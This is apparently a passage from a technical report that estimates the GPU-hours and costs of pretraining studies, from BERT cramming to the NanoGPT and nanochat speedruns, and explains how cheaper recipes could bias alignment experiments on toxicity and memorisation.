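Evaluations take much more GPU time when they require further training. Tice and colleagues' main test, which requires none, has about 33,000 prompts, counting all eight versions of each question. If each prompt is about 300 tokens long, a 6.9-billion-parameter model has to process about 10 million tokens, which takes one H100 less than half an hour at 10% utilization. O'Brien and colleagues' longest finetuning attack took 34 GPU-hours, so running it once on each of the eleven models they tested would take about 370 GPU-hours.

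In the image study, generating and judging test images took about 200 H100-hours. The 44 hours for scoring may be too low, because at the speed of the first labeling round, the main classifier alone would have needed 47 hours for a million images. Many studies of language models pay to use a commercial model to judge answers, so they also need to budget money for evaluation.

Storing checkpoints takes no GPU-hours, but they can exceed the storage quota on a shared computer. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model. One checkpoint of Pythia 6.9B is 13.7 GB with 16-bit parameters, so the full set takes 2.1 terabytes. To resume training from a checkpoint, a team also needs a more precise copy of the parameters and the two running averages that the optimizer keeps for each parameter. Saving these as well raises the size to about 96 GB per checkpoint, or 15 terabytes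 for all 154.

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the larger set would cost about $300 a month. Most projects can keep the small version of every checkpoint and the full version of only the few from which another arm might branch off later. The training text takes up another 1.1 terabytes or so for 550 billion tokens.

### From one run to a whole project

Three of these projects published enough data to compare their total computing time with that of their final models. For the final models, the table uses the two final Pythia sets, the models O'Brien and colleagues released, and the seven main models in the image study. The last row converts GB200-hours to H100-hours using the time a standard run took on each.

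| Project | Final models, GPU-hours | Whole project, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 272,140 (A100) | 544,280 | 2 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 68,000 (H100) | 136,000–238,000, if the price was $3.50 to $2 an hour | 2–3.5 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, first budget | 720–860 (H100) | 3,400 | 4–5 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, with later controls | 720–860 (H100) | 7,100–7,900 | 9–10 |

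The ratios don't measure quite the same thing. Pythia's covers only retraining, the image study's leaves out failures, and the one for O'Brien and colleagues holds only if they used the whole contract. The image study could include so many controls because a standard run cost only about $300 at the October price. Most teams that train models with billions of parameters couldn't afford to spend nine or ten times the cost of their final runs.

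For a study with large models, a reasonable estimate of the total GPU-hours is the GPU-hours of one run, times the number of full runs in the final design, times 2 to 4. A factor of 2 suits a team that copies a tested recipe and reuses published data, while 4 suits a team that needs new data, new training software or a second seed for its main experimental arms. With models so small that a run takes only a few hours, a careful search for settings can raise the factor to 10 or more.

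## Training BERT-type models on one GPU or one server

Most early research on cheap pretraining used BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. BERT-type models fill in missing words instead of writing text, so they have limited use in alignment research. But the groups that trained them on one GPU or one server tested dozens of ways to cut costs, and many of their findings also apply to the larger models in the previous sections.

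### What BERT does and what it originally cost

During pretraining, the software chooses 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The marker never appears in ordinary text, so a model trained to predict tokens only at markers would be poorly prepared for later use.

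After pretraining, a developer adds a new output layer and finetunes the model on labeled examples, usually to sort texts into categories. The standard test was GLUE, a set of eight English tasks, such as judging whether a movie review is positive or whether one sentence follows logically from another. A model's GLUE score is the average of its scores on the tasks.

BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. Each took four days to pretrain, BERT-base on 16 of Google's TPU chips and BERT-large on 64. They scored 79.6 and 82.1 on the GLUE benchmark. OpenAI's first GPT, which was the same size as BERT-base but could only use the words to the left of each position, scored 75.1.

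The number of tokens is less clear. Devlin and colleagues count about 40 passes through 3.3 billion words, which assumes sequences of 512 tokens throughout, but they used 128-token sequences for 90% of the updates. BERT-base processed 131 billion tokens if every sequence had 512 tokens, or 43 billion if the shorter sequences are taken into account. By the six-operations rule, that would take 80 to 260 A100-hours at 30% utilization. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) estimates 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for BERT-large, which is more than ten times too low because it counts the text only once.

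Universities found even the original BERT run hard to reproduce. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) describes 12 days of training on 256 low-cost T4 GPUs, about $600,000 of hardware, as reasonable for an academic setting.

### One day on one server

Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021), in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, set a limit of 24 hours on one server with eight Titan V GPUs. They put the price of a run at $50 to $100 and combined several methods that other groups had tried separately:

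- They trained BERT-large instead of BERT-base, because earlier work had found that larger models learn more in the same amount of time.
- They limited all sequences to 128 tokens. This reduced padding and left enough memory for the larger model.
- They chose the hidden tokens in advance, in ten copies of the text. Choosing new ones during training would have taken time and brought little benefit.
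- They loaded all the text into the server's main memory, so that the GPUs never had to wait for the disk.
- They computed output scores only for the hidden tokens and merged several small operations into larger ones. These software changes saved 7.3% of the training time, or 1.75 hours out of 24.
- They increased the batch from 256 sequences to at least 4,096.

Google's code would have needed 26 days on this server to train BERT-large on 256 million sequences. The new software cut this to 8.3 days with the original batch size and 2.7 days with batches of 4,096.

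That was still too long, so the team searched for the settings that worked best within a day. They tried 108 combinations of batch size, peak learning rate, warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and schedule length. After 3 hours they stopped the runs that were failing, and after 12 hours they kept the better half. The best run had a loss of 1.717 after 24 hours, compared with 2.318 for BERT-large with its original settings. Part of the gap arose because the original settings spread the learning rate's decline over 8.3 days, so the rate was still high after 24 hours. Runs with a one-day schedule did clearly better than runs with a schedule of 3 or 9 days.

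By these stopping rules, the search took at most 81 server-days, or $4,000 to $8,000.

The finished model scored 81.1 on GLUE, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. That BERT-base score is about two points higher than the one Devlin and colleagues reported, probably because Izsak and colleagues finetuned more carefully. BERT-base's score on RTE, a logical-inference task with only 2,500 training examples, rose from 66.4 to 76.5. GLUE scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. The scores in this paragraph come from GLUE's hidden test questions, while those in the rest of this section come from its public development questions.

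### One day on one GPU

*Cramming* (Geiping and Goldstein, 2022) limited training to one GPU for one day. The model could be any size and use any raw text, but it had to start from scratch and learn by filling in blanks. The rules banned existing models from every step, including data filtering, because a pretrained filter would bring in knowledge from training done outside the one-day limit. Cleaning the text with ordinary software and finetuning did not count toward the 24 hours, but finetuning had to be brief and use the same settings for every GLUE task.

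The experiments used a 2080 Ti and two newer workstation GPUs, the A4000 and A6000. At full speed, these three GPUs could perform 5 × 10¹⁸, 8 × 10¹⁸ and 13 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, respectively. The hardware for the original BERT run could have performed 680 × 10¹⁸ operations in four days at full speed, and the academic server about 86 × 10¹⁸ in one day.

Geiping and Goldstein tried many model designs, including smaller ones, and found that the final loss hardly changed with so little computing time. The table shows some of their results after a day of training on an A4000. MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

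| Model | Tokens per second | Final loss | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny variant | 1,018,000 | 3.51 | 56.1% |
| BERT-mini variant | 523,000 | 2.46 | 72.3% |
| 4 layers | 161,000 | 1.94 | 79.1% |
| 8 layers | 89,000 | 1.84 | 81.2% |
| 12 layers | 59,000 | 1.85 | 81.7% |
| 24 layers | 30,000 | 1.97 | 80.8% |
| BERT-large variant | 18,000 | 2.12 | 79.5% |

The 4-layer model processed more than five times as much text as the 24-layer one but ended with almost the same loss, because larger models learn more from each token. After roughly the first billion tokens, the loss curves of the various designs had nearly the same shape. They differed mainly by a constant factor in the number of tokens, and that factor depended on the number of parameters. Scaling laws describe the same pattern for much larger models. The pattern holds except at the extremes, such as BERT-tiny.

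The result suggests judging a proposed change to the architecture by whether it makes each update faster without removing many parameters. Geiping and Goldstein removed an extra layer before the model's output and the bias terms, which are small constants that most layers add to their output. They also moved a normalization step to the start of each block, which kept training stable at higher learning rates.

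They trained without dropout, which disables random parts of the model to prevent memorization. A model that sees each text only once can't memorize much, so dropout would have wasted updates. They also fitted the learning-rate schedule to the one-day run and increased the batch size as training progressed.

A simple filter dropped any passage with more than 0.3 tokens per character. Web markup and code often exceed this limit because they break into many short tokens. The remaining passages were then sorted so that those with common words came first. On web text, filtering raised MNLI accuracy from 79.1% to 79.9%, sorting raised it to 81.4%, and a larger batch raised it to 82.5%.

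Most of the other ideas they tried did not help. These included deep and narrow models, layers that share parameters, a replacement for attention that needs less compute, more complex optimizers, removing duplicate text, and hiding 40% of the tokens instead of 15%. Rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order, helped slightly but slowed training enough to cancel the gain.

| Pretraining | GLUE score (development questions) |
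|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| BERT's original settings, one day on an A6000 | 52.2 |
| Academic-budget recipe, one day on an A6000 | 72.9 |
| Cramming recipe, one day on a 2080 Ti | 78.3 |
| Cramming recipe, one day on an A6000 | 78.6 |
| Cramming recipe, two days on eight A6000s | 79.8 |
| Original BERT-base, fully trained | 80.9 |

The academic-budget recipe did poorly here because it was designed for eight GPUs and a larger model. A cheaply trained model can nearly match BERT's average score and still lack a particular ability. The crammed model averaged 2.3 points below BERT-base, and more than half of that gap came from CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, where it scored 44.5 and BERT scored 56.5. Sixteen times as much computing barely improved its CoLA score, though it widened the model's lead over BERT on MNLI from less than 1 point to about 3.

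Geiping and Goldstein also undid their changes one group at a time. Keeping only the minimal architecture changes lowered the score by 1.9 points, returning to the original data lowered it by 1.3, and keeping only the minimal training changes lowered it by 0.5. But the changes depended on one another. The new architecture with BERT's original training settings scored 50.2, and the original architecture with the new settings scored 27.7, because training failed. A team that tested each change separately on the original BERT could have rejected changes that worked best together.

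### A BERT-type model for $20

Portes, Trott and colleagues (2023) asked in *MosaicBERT* how quickly a well-designed model could reach a given score. They worked at MosaicML, which sold model-training services, and used a server with eight A100 GPUs. Their base model has 137 million parameters.

| GLUE score (development questions) | Hours on eight A100s | A100-hours | Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour |
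|---|---|---|---|
| 79.6 | 1.13 | 9 | $23 |
| 82.2 | 2.81 | 22 | $56 |
| 83.4 | 5.27 | 42 | $105 |

With the same data and number format, MosaicBERT reached 83.2 in 4.6 hours, while a standard BERT-base took 11.5. Much of the difference came from utilization, which was 40% for MosaicBERT and 10% for the standard model. MosaicBERT uses attention software that moves less data in and out of the GPU's main memory, does normalization in 16-bit arithmetic, and skips padding in many of its layers.

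With 64 A100s (the 40 GB version) instead of eight, the run to 79.6 took 16 minutes, but utilization fell and the total rose from about 10 to 17 GPU-hours. A team that pays by the GPU-hour should therefore use as few GPUs as its deadline allows.

The larger MosaicBERT, with 430 million parameters, overtook the base model only after 25 hours on the eight A100s. This suggests that a large model was not the best choice for the academic-budget team's one-day run, although the two groups used different GPUs and settings.

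The $20 figure comes from partway through a longer run, when the learning rate was still fairly high. To check whether this matters, Portes and colleagues compared runs with schedules of 70,000 and 178,000 updates and found that their scores followed nearly the same curve. That supports using intermediate results for BERT-type models, but both schedules were much longer than the roughly one hour of training behind the $20 figure. A schedule designed for that hour might have scored higher.

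### Retesting the shortcuts

The schedule can also make a useless method look effective. Suppose a new method and a baseline each run for 100,000 updates, and the new method finishes in 18 hours instead of 24. If researchers compare the two at 18 hours, the baseline hasn't finished its schedule. It might have done just as well with an 18-hour schedule.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, retested six methods without this flaw. They trained models for 6, 12 and 24 hours, fitted each schedule to its time budget and scored only the finished models. To allow for differences between machines, they measured the time per update on one reference GPU and multiplied it by the number of updates. The table gives GLUE scores for BERT-type models after 24 hours, averaged over three seeds. The two optimizers are compared with a baseline that uses the same number format.

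| Method | How it is supposed to save time | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer stacking | Trains a shallow model first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one | 79.4 | 78.3 |
| Layer dropping | Skips random layers during each update | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| Selective backprop | Runs the backward pass mainly on text with a high loss | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| RHO loss | Chooses text that the model predicts much worse than a small reference model does | 77.8 | 78.3 |
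| Lion | Uses only the direction of each correction, not its size | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Sophia | Adjusts each correction using an estimate of the loss curve's shape | 72.3 | 77.9 |

Kaddour and colleagues concluded that none of the six improved results on these tasks at 24 hours. Layer stacking scored 1.1 points higher than the baseline, but the baseline's scores varied by about as much between seeds, and on SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, the lead was only 0.1 points. Layer stacking did help with short runs of T5, a model that reads one text and writes another. After 6 hours, T5 scored 38.9 with layer stacking and 34.2 without it on a test of following instructions, but by 24 hours the baseline was slightly ahead.

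The two methods that select text fail partly because selection takes time. RHO loss made each update about five times slower. But neither method clearly beat the baseline even when the researchers ignored that extra time, so faster selection wouldn't have been enough to fix them. The results for the two optimizers are less general, since both can be sensitive to their settings and the models were small.

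### Later BERT-type models

A base-size BERT-type model is cheap to train only if the amount of text is small. Since 2024, some groups have trained these models on far more data instead of cutting the budget further. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained ModernBERT on 2 trillion tokens, at least 15 times as many as the original BERT. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) estimates that training a base-size model on a large chemical database would take 6.5 days on eight H200s and cost about $10,000. Training the paper's 160 models of various sizes took the team 18 months on a shared university computer.

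Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right. In *$100K or 100 Days*, they timed training on the kinds of GPUs that universities have. They found that four GPUs could reproduce Pythia 1B in 18 days (72 GPU-days), while the original run took 64 GPUs three days (192 GPU-days).

### What carries over to alignment experiments

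The safest methods to reuse are those that speed up each update without changing what the model learns. Skipping padding, for example, would have shortened the runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. MosaicML used many of these design choices in its GPT-type models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Other savings don't transfer. A GPT-type model learns from every token, so it can't compute output scores for only 15% of them, and 128-token sequences are too short for most conversations.

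A fixed budget is also useful for alignment experiments. A team should choose the budget first, fit the training schedule to it, and count any extra work its method requires. But equal time isn't always the right comparison. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* compares models both at equal tokens and at equal computing. Equal tokens suit an alignment study of how a certain kind of text affects a model. To test whether one training objective makes a model safe with less computing than another, a team should give both equal GPU time.

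Small models also make it practical to repeat runs. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), a study of Icelandic models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, ran each arm with two seeds at the three smallest sizes and one seed at the larger sizes. It also tested whether starting from existing parameters could halve the training, by comparing models trained that way with models trained from scratch on twice as much text. An alignment team could use the same design to decide whether it needs to pretrain from scratch.

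BERT-type models are poor subjects for most alignment experiments. They can't carry on a conversation, refuse a request or explain a decision, so researchers can't use them to test for deception or resistance to jailbreaks. Comparing how models trained on different stories fill in the blank in a sentence about what an AI would do would mostly measure which words each model associates with AI. Finetuning the models to choose between two actions wouldn't help much either, because the labeled examples would teach them which one to choose.

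BERT-type models also don't save money compared with GPT-type models of similar size. The $20 MosaicBERT run took 9 A100-hours. Korbak and colleagues' GPT-type models have nearly as many parameters, and each took an estimated 7 to 10 A100-hours. The GPT-type models can also write text that researchers can score for toxicity or private information.

BERT-type models are more useful for filtering the training data of other models. Warner and colleagues note that they classify text well for their size compared with larger GPT-type models, and O'Brien and colleagues used a small BERT-type classifier in their biology filter. By the two-operations rule, a 137-million-parameter classifier could process 550 billion tokens in about 140 H100-hours at 30% utilization. A 7-billion-parameter classifier would need about 7,200 H100-hours, a third of the time needed to train a model of that size on the same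 text at the same utilization. A team can usually finetune a published BERT-type model for filtering, and would need to pretrain its own only if no existing model covered the language or subject.

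## Cheaper training of GPT-type models

Much of the recent work on cheaper pretraining for GPT-type models happens in public contests, where anyone can submit faster training code. In two years, contestants cut the time to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed quality on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds. Alignment researchers can reuse this code, but some of the savings come from changes that could hide or distort the effects they want to measure.

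### Two contests

The NanoGPT speedrun began in 2024, with rules published in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). Entrants compete to train a model fastest on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out pages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, had reached this loss in 45 minutes with his reproduction of GPT-2 small. Entrants may change almost anything except the text. Because the loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average meets the target.

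By January 2025 the NanoGPT speedrun record was just under three minutes. It hardly changed until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, the last at about 86 seconds (METR, 2026). In June 2026, Recursive, a company that builds software to run such experiments automatically, reported a time of 77.5 seconds in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The previous best was 79.7 seconds.

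Karpathy's nanochat is a larger project, with roughly 8,000 lines of code covering every stage from splitting text into tokens to chatting with the finished model. When it came out, Willison reported in *nanochat* that 4 hours on eight H100s, rented for about $24 an hour, could produce a model that holds a conversation, and 12 hours could produce one slightly better than the largest GPT-2. The contest built on nanochat measures the time needed to beat that GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. The project's *Leaderboard* estimates that OpenAI's original 2019 run cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips. In January 2026, Karpathy needed 3.04 hours and about $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The lowest published time is 1.65 hours, but it comes from *train your own chatgpt*, a blog post by the software company Apidog,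 which is a weaker source than the project's own records.

The table prices both contests at the October transaction rate of $2.74 per H100-hour.

| Contest | Starting time on eight H100s | Cost | Lowest reported time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 124 million parameters | 45 minutes | $16 | 77.5 seconds | $0.47 |
| nanochat, to beat the largest GPT-2 | 12 hours | $263 | 1.65 hours | $36 |

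The speedrun's time excludes compilation, which translates the training code into fast GPU programs. Compilation takes about five minutes the first time and costs $1.83 on eight rented GPUs, almost four times as much as the record run. Anyone who isn't competing can save money by using one GPU, because they then pay for only one during compilation. Training takes about eight times as long but produces the same model.

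Most of the speedup comes from the model learning more per token. The three-minute version of the speedrun trains on 0.73 billion tokens, while Karpathy's original needed 10 billion. That is about 14 times fewer tokens in 15 times less time, so the GPUs processed each token only about 10% faster.

### Where the speedup came from

Jordan and colleagues list the record time after each change. The speedup from a change is the previous record time divided by the new one. Each total below is the product of the speedups in one category up to January 2025.

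| Source of the gain | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Better learning rate, and rotary embeddings to encode word order | 1.43 |
| The Muon optimizer | 1.63 |
| Other changes to the architecture | 3.1 |
| Longer sequences with limited attention | 1.61 |
| Lower-precision numbers | 1.14 |
| Software upgrade, batch size and mixed small changes | 1.17 |
| All together | 15.3 |

These shares are approximate because many records combined several changes, and each change was tested on top of the ones before it, so a different order would have given different shares. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from databases, warns that its records are not controlled comparisons. The paper also reports a separate experiment, with matched settings and several seeds, to find out which changes mattered. Its record run reached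 the target after only 100 updates, while the learning rate was still rising. The schedule was designed for a 45-minute run, so most of it was never used.

Few of the ideas were new. METR estimates that simple or moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a new software library, account for a factor of 21 out of the total 31 by March 2026. Ideas invented during the contest contributed a factor of only 1.6. Most parts of the recipe already have a track record elsewhere, which helps anyone who wants to borrow it.

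### How Muon works

An optimizer turns the gradient, which lists the direction each parameter should move, into an update to the parameters. The standard optimizer, AdamW, scales each parameter's update separately, according to how large its recent gradients were. Muon instead treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and updates the whole matrix at once.

Any matrix G can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

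where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of each direction, called its singular value. A few strong directions usually dominate a gradient. Muon averages recent gradients and then replaces the result with approximately U Vᵀ, which keeps all the directions but makes them about equally strong. This lets the layer learn from weak directions that would otherwise hardly affect the update.

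Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon divides G by its overall size to get a matrix X, and then repeats the following step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The step keeps the directions unchanged and turns each singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five repetitions, a value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. Starting values of 0.1 and 1 end at 0.71 and 0.70, so a hundredfold difference disappears. The results don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that this hardly matters. They chose the coefficients to raise small values as fast as possible. The step consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, and it works with 16-bit numbers.

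Muon applies only to the matrices inside the model. In the speedrun, AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and single numbers.

Muon's developers claim that a model trained with it learns about 1.5 times as much per token, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the training time. The first two Muon records cut the time from 31.4 to 22.3 minutes, a factor of 1.41, which is roughly consistent with the claim. The overhead must have been larger at first, since spreading Muon's calculations across the eight GPUs later saved another 14%.

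### Whether the gains last in larger models

Jordan and colleagues scaled up the October 2024 version of their recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's recipe, a factor of 2.5. At 124 million parameters, the same version was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting point. The two comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that the gain shrinks as the model grows.

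In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers, tuning each separately at four model sizes. Muon and the optimizers most similar to it were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls.

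Muon has nevertheless spread to very large models. METR lists the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among those trained with it. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a study of how to divide a model among many GPUs, a run with Muon on about a trillion tokens had a lower loss than the runs with AdamW. The study included that run only to show that the software supports Muon, so the difference shouldn't be read as a measured gain. For a model with a billion or more parameters, a planner should assume that Muon saves about 10% of the hours, or about 70 hours on one of the 790-hour runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

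Tuning the recipe further is rarely worthwhile for a single project. One track of the speedrun counts updates instead of seconds. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) says that this track fixes the text, batch size and architecture, and that the starting code needs 3,325 updates. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents lowered the record from 2,990 to 2,930 updates in about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 H200-hours. The average run took 1.4 GPU-hours, so a 2% reduction saves less than two GPU-minutes per run. It would take about 500,000 more runs to save as much GPU time as the search used. The company, which used idle GPUs, said in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it had no strong conviction that methods from such a contest would scale.

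Some records also depend on exploiting the rules. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* criticizes the speedrun for this and for missing effects that depend on scale. In a related contest, which allows five minutes on one GPU, Recursive had to remove small tricks from the previous best entry before comparing that entry with its own. A team that borrows a record recipe should therefore read the code, and may be better off with a slightly older version of the recipe.

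### Architecture and attention

One record in October 2024 cut the time by a third, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, with a group of small changes:

- QK-norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, so that their products cannot become too large.
- ReLU², applied inside each layer, sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones.
- Some matrices start at zero, so each layer at first passes its input through unchanged.
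- Padding the embedding table to a rounder size makes it faster to multiply.

Later record-setting runs added shortcuts that carry a token's original embedding to deeper layers, and used separate tables for input and output. They also added value embeddings, which are extra lookup tables whose rows feed into the attention layers. Like the lookup tables in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained, these store many parameters but need little computing. Jordan and colleagues doubt that every change would help larger models, and give the example of logit softcapping, which limits how large the model's output scores can become.

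The largest single gain after that came from changing the attention method. The older code trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and compared every token with all earlier ones. In November 2024, an entrant packed text into sequences of about 64,000 tokens and compared each token only with those in a limited window before it. This cut the training time by 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Long sequences break up fewer documents, and the window limits the computation needed for attention. Starting with a short window and lengthening it during training cut the time by another 7%.

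Packing also needs care in ordinary pretraining. Gao and colleagues found that blocking attention between unrelated documents improved the model and sped up training. Starting every sequence at the beginning of a document also improved their results, even though it meant discarding some text.

### Eight-bit and four-bit numbers

An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the contests show much smaller savings. In the speedrun, 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer and two other changes together cut training time by 8%. In nanochat, 8-bit training and a slightly deeper model together cut training time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, or 4%. The savings are smaller because only the matrix products run faster, and the GPU also has to convert numbers between formats and wait for data from memory.

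In 8-bit training, rounding errors can build up and make the run unstable or the model worse. The trillion-token runs in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used MXFP8, a format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. Two runs that divided the model among GPUs in different ways differed in validation loss by only 0.0022 on average. This shows that 8-bit training can remain stable over a long run. Both runs used the 8-bit format, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the format reduces the model's quality.

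Four-bit training needs newer GPUs, such as the B200, because neither the A100 nor the H100 has hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. For runs the size of those in an alignment study, 16-bit training is simpler. It gives up a saving of 4% to 8%, but that is worth it to rule out low precision as the cause of a surprising result.

### Better text

Nanochat entrants can choose their own training text, which the speedrun doesn't allow. In March 2026, switching to ClimbMix, a filtered collection published by NVIDIA, cut the time to beat GPT-2 by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. That was more than five times the reduction from doubling the batch size a month earlier. AI agents then found about 20 smaller improvements that together brought the time down to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch*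 (2026).

Labeling training text with its source can also save tokens. Gao and colleagues put the web address of each document's source in front of the text for the first 90% of training, and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would work without it. They excluded the address from the loss. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A standard model scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. At the speed their GPUs reached, training on the 80 billion tokens saved would have taken about 800 H100-hours.

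Scrambled addresses also worked, so the addresses seem to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Each version had only one training run, though the researchers argue that results should vary little between runs. The improvement also appeared at other model sizes and on two other collections of text.

### What academic hardware can do

Universities rarely have eight H100s available. *$100K or 100 Days* surveyed academic researchers about the hardware they have, and Khandelwal and colleagues then used about 2,000 GPU-hours to time known models on such machines. Pythia 1B took 72 GPU-days to train, compared with 192 originally.

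Most of that saving probably comes from newer GPUs. Finishing in 72 GPU-days requires about 292 trillion FLOP/s per GPU by the six-operations rule. That is 94% of an A100's peak, which no real training run achieves, but only 30% of an H100's. The original run reached 34% of peak on A100s, so a lab that still has A100s should expect closer to the original 192 GPU-days.

Desktop machines are a newer option. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) trained a 20-layer nanochat model on two DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA computers with enough memory for models of this size. After 5.2 billion tokens, the model's CORE score was 0.092, far below GPT-2's 0.257. Its loss fell to 1.00 bits per byte during training but ended at 1.07. A normal run usually ends near its lowest loss, so something probably went wrong, and the score is a poor guide to what the hardware can achieve.

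The same study's speed measurements are more useful. One DGX Spark trained a 12-layer test model at about 36,700 tokens per second, while each H100 in the three-minute speedrun trained a model of about 12 layers at about 507,000. At the Spark's speed, training a model like the ones Korbak and colleagues used would take about 25 hours. A researcher with one Spark could repeat their whole study in about a month.

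### What the 124-million-parameter experiment would cost now

Korbak and colleagues' 48 runs together processed as much text as 27 full-length ones. The cautious way to repeat the study with the newer code is to keep the original 3.32 billion tokens and use only the faster software. The other way also relies on the faster learning the recipe allows, and stops at 0.73 billion tokens.

The table uses the speed of the three-minute speedrun on one H100 and allows five minutes per run for compilation.

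| Version | Tokens per run | GPU-hours per full run | GPU-hours for all 48 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, estimated | 3.32 billion | 7–10 (A100) | 200–270 (A100) | $300–$400 |
| New code, same number of tokens | 3.32 billion | 1.8 (H100) | 53 (H100) | $145 |
| New code, fewer tokens | 0.73 billion | 0.4 (H100) | 15 (H100) | $40 |

The search for good settings would now cost more than the final runs. The hypothetical search of 288 full runs described earlier would take about 550 H100-hours ($1,500) with the original number of tokens, and about 140 H100-hours ($380) with the shorter runs.

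These estimates assume that the altered objectives run as fast as the standard one, which won't always be true. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, also requires predicting rewards. A later speedrun record computes the standard loss in a single fast GPU program, which a team would have to replace to try unlikelihood training. The three-minute version from early 2025 predates that program and is probably easier to modify. Another entrant discovered that one of the settings had had no effect in the compiled code for months, so a team should also check that its change alters the training.

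Nanochat is the more suitable starting point for a model that can answer questions. Pretraining costs $36 to $48 per run, so a study with five arms and three seeds per arm would cost about $540 to $720 before chat training. Ponkshe and colleagues have used nanochat's designs for controlled experiments, with models from 400 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They compared each altered model with a baseline that had the same architecture and was trained on enough extra text to use about the same number of operations. But a nanochat speedrun takes only 13 H100-hours, a sixtieth of what a 1.7-billion-parameter run takes in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, and a model with so little training may not show effects that appear in better models.

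### How a cheap recipe can change the result

The contests reward a low loss or a high benchmark score, and neither necessarily tracks the behavior under study. Even general ability doesn't follow the loss exactly. Gao and colleagues' standard model, trained on 240 billion tokens, predicted text clearly better than the model trained with web addresses, yet the two had equal benchmark averages. A cheaper recipe with the same loss might still change how often a model produces insults or repeats a phone number. Researchers should measure that behavior in the baseline before they trust the recipe.

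Filters that select well-written, informative pages probably also remove much of the abuse, spam and personal information that an alignment study needs. If the baseline model rarely produces toxic text, even a useful training method can't show much improvement. The experiment should therefore use the original corpus, which for Korbak and colleagues' study is the Pile. This gives up the savings from better data, which in nanochat came to 0.74 hours on eight GPUs, or about $16 per run.

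Reducing the number of tokens could weaken the effect even with the right corpus. Training on 0.73 billion tokens instead of 3.32 billion exposes the model to less than a quarter as much personal information, and a phone number that appears nine times in the longer run will appear about twice in the shorter one. Models mostly memorize strings that are repeated in the training data, so the baseline might leak less for reasons unrelated to the training method. Faster learning per token may offset some of this, but the contests don't measure memorization. For the personal-information task, keeping all 3.32 billion tokens is worth the extra $4 per run. Toxicity is probably less sensitive to the number of tokens, since the model can learn an abusive style from many different documents.

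Training settings can also favor one arm. Contestants have tuned the learning rate, batch size and schedule of these recipes over thousands of runs, all with the standard objective. An altered objective that needs a lower learning rate would start at a disadvantage, much as AdamW looks worse than it is when researchers tune only its competitor. Arms that differ only in their text should all use the same recipe. If the objective differs, each arm, including the baseline, needs its own search over these settings with the same number of runs, which is easier now that each run takes less compute.

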